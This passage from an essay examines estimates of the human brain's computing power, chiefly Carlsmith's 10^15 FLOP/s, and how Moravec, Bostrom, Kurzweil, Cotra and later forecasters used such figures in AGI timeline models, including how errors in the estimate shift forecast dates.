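The best evidence for the functional method would be a small network that matches a brain region across its full range of tasks. Carlsmith suggests two projects for the retina. Researchers could look for the smallest networks that predict its spikes at different levels of accuracy, or they could extend Moravec's estimate to more of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion, without reproducing individual spikes. If both projects produced similar estimates, the choice of retina model would matter much less.

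For the visual cortex, researchers could work out how large a classifier would have to be to recognise unfamiliar and altered images as reliably as people do. There has been some progress. Carlsmith reports that Kolesnikov and colleagues (2020) improved the best result on a difficult set of real-world photographs by 25%, reaching 80% accuracy when the network could make five guesses per image. Their network, BiT-L, led him to consider a performance correction of 100.

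If researchers knew the performance correction exactly, the visual cortex estimate's standard deviation would fall from 1.6 to about 1.3, and with no correlation, the two methods would get almost equal weight. If they instead knew exactly how many FLOP each spike requires, the synapse-based estimate's standard deviation would fall from 1.2 to 0.7, and its weight would rise from 63% to 84%.

Several projects could narrow down the mechanistic estimates. With more time, Carlsmith would first have researched whether programs can model groups of neurons instead of individual ones. Other projects could test how small a network can be and still imitate a detailed model of a neuron. A more ambitious project would be to simulate the worm *C. elegans* well enough to reproduce its behaviour in many situations, and then see how much detail can be removed from the simulation while still reproducing that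 behaviour.

Whole animals could also help with functional estimates. Merel and colleagues (2020) built a virtual rodent that learned to run, leap and rear, and Carlsmith suggests comparing its abilities with those of a real rodent. If a machine matched everything a rodent does, researchers would no longer have to guess what share of the brain performs a given task, but they would still have to scale up from a rodent's brain to a human one.

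### Later work that uses the same figure

The estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s can seem better supported than it is as other authors adopt it. For example, Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, predicts how many AI systems with mind-like traits will exist in the coming decades. One of his two approaches considers how many such systems the world's AI chips could run, and he defers to Carlsmith for this figure for the human brain.

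Shiller's use of Carlsmith's figure is reasonable in a report about something else, but it doesn't further confirm the number. Any error in Carlsmith's figure is also in Shiller's, so averaging the two wouldn't reduce the uncertainty. The same applies to the AGI timeline model by Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, which draws on his analysis and uses about the same value.

Some of the older estimates also aren't independent of each other. Drexler's work inspired part of Amodei's argument about image classifiers and the visual cortex, which Carlsmith then developed into his own estimates. Their figures differ because they chose different inputs.

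A summary can also change what a figure means. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that Carlsmith's four methods converge on a range of about 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s, but the two numbers come from separate judgements. Someone who took the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale would get 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times Carlsmith's median for a model with every neuron and synapse.

A paper that uses a different number isn't necessarily a new check either. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) estimates how many human brains' worth of machine computation a civilisation could run on its energy supply. He uses 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and takes these figures from reviews that count events at synapses. His number doesn't come from Carlsmith, but it rests on the same general method, and he makes no functional estimate to compare it with.

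Sharma describes the figure as a rough yardstick, and his results depend heavily on it. He calculates that all the energy people used in 2024 could power about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s of computing. That equals 2 billion brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each, 20 billion at 10^15, or 200 million at 10^17.

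## Using the brain estimate in an AGI timeline model

An error in the brain estimate affects a forecast date less than it affects Sharma's count of brains. Computing power grows exponentially, so an estimate that is ten times too low may shift the date by only a few years.

Forecasters have used both kinds of brain estimate in compute-anchored timeline models, which predict when AGI will arrive based on when enough computing power will be available. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil estimated when a computer could run a program as capable as the brain. Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train such a program, which takes far more computation than running it.

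### Moravec's dates from the retina

Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power in 1974, before he worked from the retina. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. He recalls thinking that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this speed in about ten years by connecting a million single-chip computers.

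In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used the retina-based figure of 10^13 and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach it by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later, he had raised the figure to 10^14 and lowered the price to $1,000, so his prediction required 100 times as much computing power per dollar. His date was still about 2030 because data from the 1990s showed that the price of computing was falling faster than before.

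In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec explained why he looked at cheap computers. He expected supercomputers to pass his brain estimate within a decade, but saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to make one artificial person when millions of real people were available. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

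He also used chess to check the retina figure. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But this is another guess about how much of the brain a task uses. A third or a three-hundredth would be about as plausible, and would put the brain at roughly 10^13 or 10^15 instructions per second.

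Hardware largely kept up with his forecasts. Several supercomputers exceeded 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2020 the V100 chip offered about 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times his 1988 target, for roughly $10,000. At that price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, a tenth of his 1998 target, with up to ten years left to reach it.

None of this hardware produced AGI when it arrived. Moravec's point about price explains some of the delay, because AI researchers rarely had the largest machines to themselves. In 2004, the robotics company SEEGRID was building self-navigating vehicles with onboard computers that ran at about 10^9 operations per second, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

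### Bostrom's two bounds

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom took Moravec's functional estimate of 10^14 operations per second as the lower bound on the brain's computing power and his own synapse-based estimate of about 10^17 as the upper bound. He attributed the gap to redundancy, since many neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months, and he expected supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. The bounds differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, so the disagreement between the methods moved his expected date by 10 to 15 years. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to such machines.

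These hardware forecasts were accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by 2005, and Fugaku reached about 4 × 10^17 by 2020. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that computers had passed Moravec's figure but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

Bostrom's upper bound depends heavily on his assumption that each synapse carries about 100 signals a second. With Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz and one operation per signal, Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses would give 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^14 operations per second. His upper and lower bounds would then almost coincide, and his latest date for the hardware would have been around 2010 instead of 2024.

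Bostrom also gave a reason to be wary of using the lower bound in a forecast. To build AGI with only 10^14 operations per second, programmers must know how to replace groups of neurons with something simpler. If they can learn this only by first simulating a whole brain neuron by neuron, the first AGI will need computing power closer to the upper bound. Deep learning has weakened this argument, because engineers can train a network to do a task without modelling the neurons that do it in a brain.

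### Kurzweil's margin for caution

In 2005, Kurzweil used functional estimates of the brain's computing power for human-level AI. These ranged from 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second, and he adopted 10^16 to be conservative. He used his synapse-based estimate of 10^19 only for "uploading" a particular person, since copying someone's memories and personality might require a model of individual neurons and their parts.

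Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 early in the 2010s, $1,000 computers to reach it by around 2020, and the software to follow about a decade later. The publisher of his book *The Singularity is Nearer* gives his date for human-level machine intelligence as 2029.

Kurzweil argued that his forecasts didn't require a precise brain estimate. He calculated that if his estimate were 1,000 times too low, his predicted date would be delayed by only about eight years, or about fifteen years if it were a million times too low. These delays are short because he expected the growth of computing to keep accelerating.

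The price of computing power fell more slowly than he predicted. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2020, a thousandth of his target. The margin he added for caution explains only part of this shortfall, since $1,000 would not have bought even 10^14 FLOP/s, his lowest functional estimate.

| Forecast | Brain figure (operations per second) | Predicted hardware date | Hardware by 2020 |
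|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13, retina | $10,000 computer by 2020 to 2030 | About 10^14 for $10,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14, retina | $1,000 computer by about 2030 | About 10^13 for $1,000 |
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10^14, retina | Supercomputer by 2004 to 2008 | 2.6 × 10^14 in 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10^17, synapses | Supercomputer by 2015 to 2024 | 4 × 10^17 in 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16, functional with a margin | $1,000 computer by about 2020 | About 10^13 for $1,000 |

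These dates depend more on the type of computer than on the method used to estimate the brain's computing power. A supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second by 2005, about 25 years before he expected a $1,000 machine to do so.

### Cotra's model of training

A computer that can run a program as capable as the brain may be useless for AGI if nobody has such a program. Moravec thought robots would learn their skills on factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of their own, but his forecast dates were for the robots' own computers. Cotra based her forecast mainly on the computation needed for training.

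Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarises her framework as one that treats compute as a key bottleneck. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
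2. Reduce that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Multiply the FLOP a dollar buys by the dollars a developer would spend, to get the FLOP available each year.
4. Calculate the chance that the available FLOP meet the requirement.

Cotra's timeline model uses the brain estimate in its first step. Her central figure for the brain is about 10^15 FLOP/s, and her central figure for a transformative model is ten times higher, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the work the model does in one second when running at a human pace.

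She added the factor of ten because of "qualitative considerations" about how sophisticated the neural networks of 2020 seemed. Comparisons with animals can test this kind of adjustment. If a network that uses as much computation as a bee's brain performs worse than a bee, a transformative model will probably need more computation than the human brain uses. A later comparison of bees and image classifiers at learning new categories from a few examples pointed slightly the other way, suggesting that a transformative model would need less computation than the human brain. But the comparison covered only one narrow visual task, so it can't settle how efficient networks are at other tasks.

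Someone who replaces Cotra's brain figure with a functional estimate but keeps the extra factor of ten for unsophisticated designs could be counting the same shortcoming twice. The compute an image classifier uses already reflects how efficient current networks are, and the performance correction allows for what they still do badly.

#### From FLOP/s to training compute

Cotra calculates the computation needed to train the model as:

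training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters, the weights that training sets. K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to work before it is clear whether a change to it has improved or worsened its performance. H might be a second or less for predicting the next word and months for running a research project.

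To estimate P, Cotra started from the 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter that typical networks use to process an input. She assumed that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, which gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would then have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on about 3 × 10^14.

Synapses enter this calculation twice. Carlsmith's case for 10^15 FLOP/s is based mostly on them, and Cotra also used his figures to support her rate of 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. She compared parameters to synapses, which each receive a spike about 0.1 to 2 times a second. So it is unsurprising that her parameter count is close to the number of synapses in the brain, and the match doesn't independently support either figure.

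The median training requirement ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon length. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, even the lower figure equals roughly 30 million years of experience. Fugaku could simultaneously run 400 copies of a program that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but it would take about 800,000 years to perform 10^31 FLOP.

#### Weights on the training anchors

Cotra considered six hypotheses about the training requirement. Three are versions of the formula above with short, medium and long horizons, and together they receive most of the weight. The other three start from different biological quantities:

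- The genome anchor uses the same 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but assumes that the model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Thirty years at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median was about 10^28, since things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, and she gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.
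- The evolution anchor starts from the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, most of them in tiny worms.

She left 10% for the possibility that all six hypotheses greatly underestimate the requirement.

These weights concern the amount of computation needed for training and don't show how much Cotra trusted synapse-based or functional estimates. She had already included both kinds of evidence in the brain figure, through Carlsmith's analysis, before she weighted the anchors. A reader who trusts functional estimates more than Carlsmith does should change F and can leave the anchor weights unchanged.

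According to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's 2020 forecast gave TAI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A later post there, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), reports that by 2022 she had moved her median from 2052 to 2040.

### Years per factor of ten

We can use Cotra's formula to calculate how much an error in the brain estimate changes the date. In her neural network hypotheses, P rises in proportion to F, so training compute grows as F^(1 + α). If α is 0.8, a model that needs ten times the FLOP/s takes about 63 times (10^1.8) as much computation to train.

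How long developers take to make up the difference depends on the growth of effective compute, which is the computation they can afford multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the brain estimate is too low by d orders of magnitude, then:

delay in years = (1 + α) × d ÷ log₁₀(g)

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The post puts actual growth at 10.7-fold, a figure from a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data and projections. Computing power contributes a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3. The table uses α = 0.8 and adds a slower and a faster rate for comparison.

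| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if the brain needs ten times as much | Difference between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.0 years | 24 years |
| 3.6× (Cotra's expectation) | 3.2 years | 13 years |
| 10.7× (Crox, from Epoch AI's figures) | 1.7 years | 7.0 years |
| 15× (5× computing power, 3× algorithms) | 1.5 years | 6.1 years |

The result is less sensitive to α. At 10.7-fold growth, a tenfold error shifts the timeline by 1.5 years if α is 0.5 and by 1.9 years if α is 1.

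The calculation overstates the effect on Cotra's complete forecast, because some of her anchors are less sensitive to the brain estimate. Training compute rises only in proportion to F under the genome anchor, which fixes the parameter count, and only in proportion to the brain's FLOP/s under the lifetime anchor. The evolution anchor doesn't use the human brain figure directly.

But the table could also make the brain estimate look less important than it is, because developers can't multiply their spending every year indefinitely. If growth slows to a doubling each year before AGI arrives, raising the brain estimate from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s delays the forecast by 24 years. The estimate therefore matters more to a forecaster who expects growth to slow first than to one who expects AGI within a few years.

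The brain estimate is also one of several very uncertain inputs. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Cotra said that her estimate of the compute needed for training spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The brain estimate's range of four orders of magnitude becomes a range of 7.2 orders in training compute, about the same as the gap between her short-horizon and long-horizon medians. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

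#### The error in the growth rate

The main problem with Cotra's forecast was the rate of algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be about 30% a year but was about 200%. Her main evidence came from Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

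The forecast depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. In a simple extrapolation from there, effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year would reach 10^31 FLOP in about 2034 and 10^38 in about 2047. At 10.7-fold growth, it would reach them in about 2028 and 2035. Moving the 2047 date to 2035 while keeping growth at 3.6-fold would require lowering the brain estimate by nearly four orders of magnitude, from 10^15 to about 10^11 FLOP/s. Cotra's median was later than any of these dates, partly because she also gave weight to more demanding anchors.

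Algorithmic progress is another problem for functional estimates, because they depend on when engineers built the machine. If a new network does the same job with a tenth of the computation, the functional estimate falls by a factor of ten, while a synapse-based estimate stays the same. Someone who uses the new network in a model that starts in 2020 would count its efficiency twice if they also included it in algorithmic progress after 2020.

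### Objections to anchoring on the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, objects to using brain estimates to predict when AGI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues with an imaginary Moravec who expects strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers should reach 10^13 operations per second. This Moravec says that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years.

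Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but he thinks they know very little about the other two. Not knowing any one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast. The short delays in the table above don't answer this objection, because they show only the effect of errors in the brain estimate, with everything else held fixed.

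Yudkowsky is also confident that a skilled designer could build a mind as capable as a human one with fewer operations than the brain uses. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second, while a neuron can fire only about 200 times, so the brain must run huge numbers of neurons in parallel. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one, but a parallel machine generally can't imitate a fast serial one. Neurons are also noisy, and he estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows.

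These are good reasons to think that the brain's FLOP/s exceed the minimum, but they don't show by how much, or when anyone will learn to match the brain with fewer. The energy comparison is particularly hard to convert into a number of FLOP, because a brain could waste most of its energy pumping ions and still need every spike.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still finds it useful. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats the method as a way to set bounds on the date of AGI. This fits the idea of a sufficient budget. If a known training method would work with a certain amount of computation, AGI should be possible by the time developers can afford that amount, and a better method could bring it sooner.

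But the bound depends on the assumption that the method would work at that scale. Moravec's and Bostrom's thresholds did not work as bounds because, when supercomputers reached 10^14 operations per second, researchers had neither the software nor a way to train it.

Events since 2020 have partly supported each side. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that progress has mostly followed smooth trends in computation, as Cotra's method requires, without the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected. It also credits his argument that AGI would arrive before 2050, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something else first. Cotra's largest error was her estimate of how fast algorithms improve, which falls under the second of Yudkowsky's three factors.

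Other critics focused on how Cotra handled uncertainty. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depends on one or two inputs, and that its algorithm forecast rests on little evidence. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it treats quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single values. Cotra gave the brain estimate a full probability distribution, but not the rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to matter more.

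#### The cost of running an AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders object from the opposite direction, with a much higher brain estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Their case against transformative AGI by 2043 depends partly on the cost of running AGI, which must be low enough for each AGI to compete with human workers. It isn't enough for one developer to afford one training run.

The brain estimate affects when AGI becomes cheap to run much more than when someone first builds it. At the V100's price, 10^20 FLOP/s would take a million chips and cost about $10 billion, while 10^15 FLOP/s would take ten chips and cost about $100,000. Higher spending can bring forward the first training run, but it doesn't make an hour of computation cheaper. If the cost of running a given model halves every two years, this gap of five orders of magnitude takes about 33 years to close. Under Cotra's formula, at 10.7-fold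 growth, the same gap would delay training by less than nine years.

The main objection to using the high brain estimate in a timeline model is that an AGI probably needs far less computing power, as Carlsmith's analysis suggests. Someone can accept the high figure for simulating a brain and still expect engineers to use a different design that is cheaper to run. However, if the right figure for an AGI is even 10^17, the first AGI could be too expensive to replace many workers for several years.

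### What newer models use

Tom Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's general approach and adds the effect of AI on AI research, which speeds up as AI systems take over more of it. Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into the model, the date moved to 2030. The brain estimate still matters, but when growth is faster, a tenfold change in the estimate moves the AGI date by fewer years.

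Epoch AI also published a forecasting method in 2023, the "direct approach", that starts from scaling laws instead of the brain. Scaling laws describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers use more computation. Researchers use them to estimate how much training it would take before a judge could no longer tell long passages of the model's work from a person's. This method doesn't require counting synapses or guessing a task share, but it assumes that a model that can imitate human work well enough can also do that work.

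The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on measurements of AI systems. Its August 2026 update cites time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Coding uplift is the increase in programmers' productivity from using AI. None of these measures requires an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

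This kind of time horizon is easy to confuse with Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns feedback during training. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats her short-horizon hypothesis as ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. But a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word might be able to complete a task that takes people hours. On the extrapolation from GPT-3, effective compute also won't reach the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP until about 2028, so the main test of the hypothesis hasn't happened yet.

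Forecasters who use time horizons have to choose a threshold. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI systems would seriously begin to improve themselves once their horizon was between a few weeks and a few months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, raising the threshold from three weeks of work (about 120 hours) to three months (about 500 hours) delays the forecast date by only eight or nine months.

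Time horizons, like functional estimates, compare a machine with a person on a task, but in a time horizon the machine does the whole task, so nobody has to scale up from a brain region. METR's tasks are mostly in software, however, so a forecaster must still judge whether success on them carries over to the other things people do.
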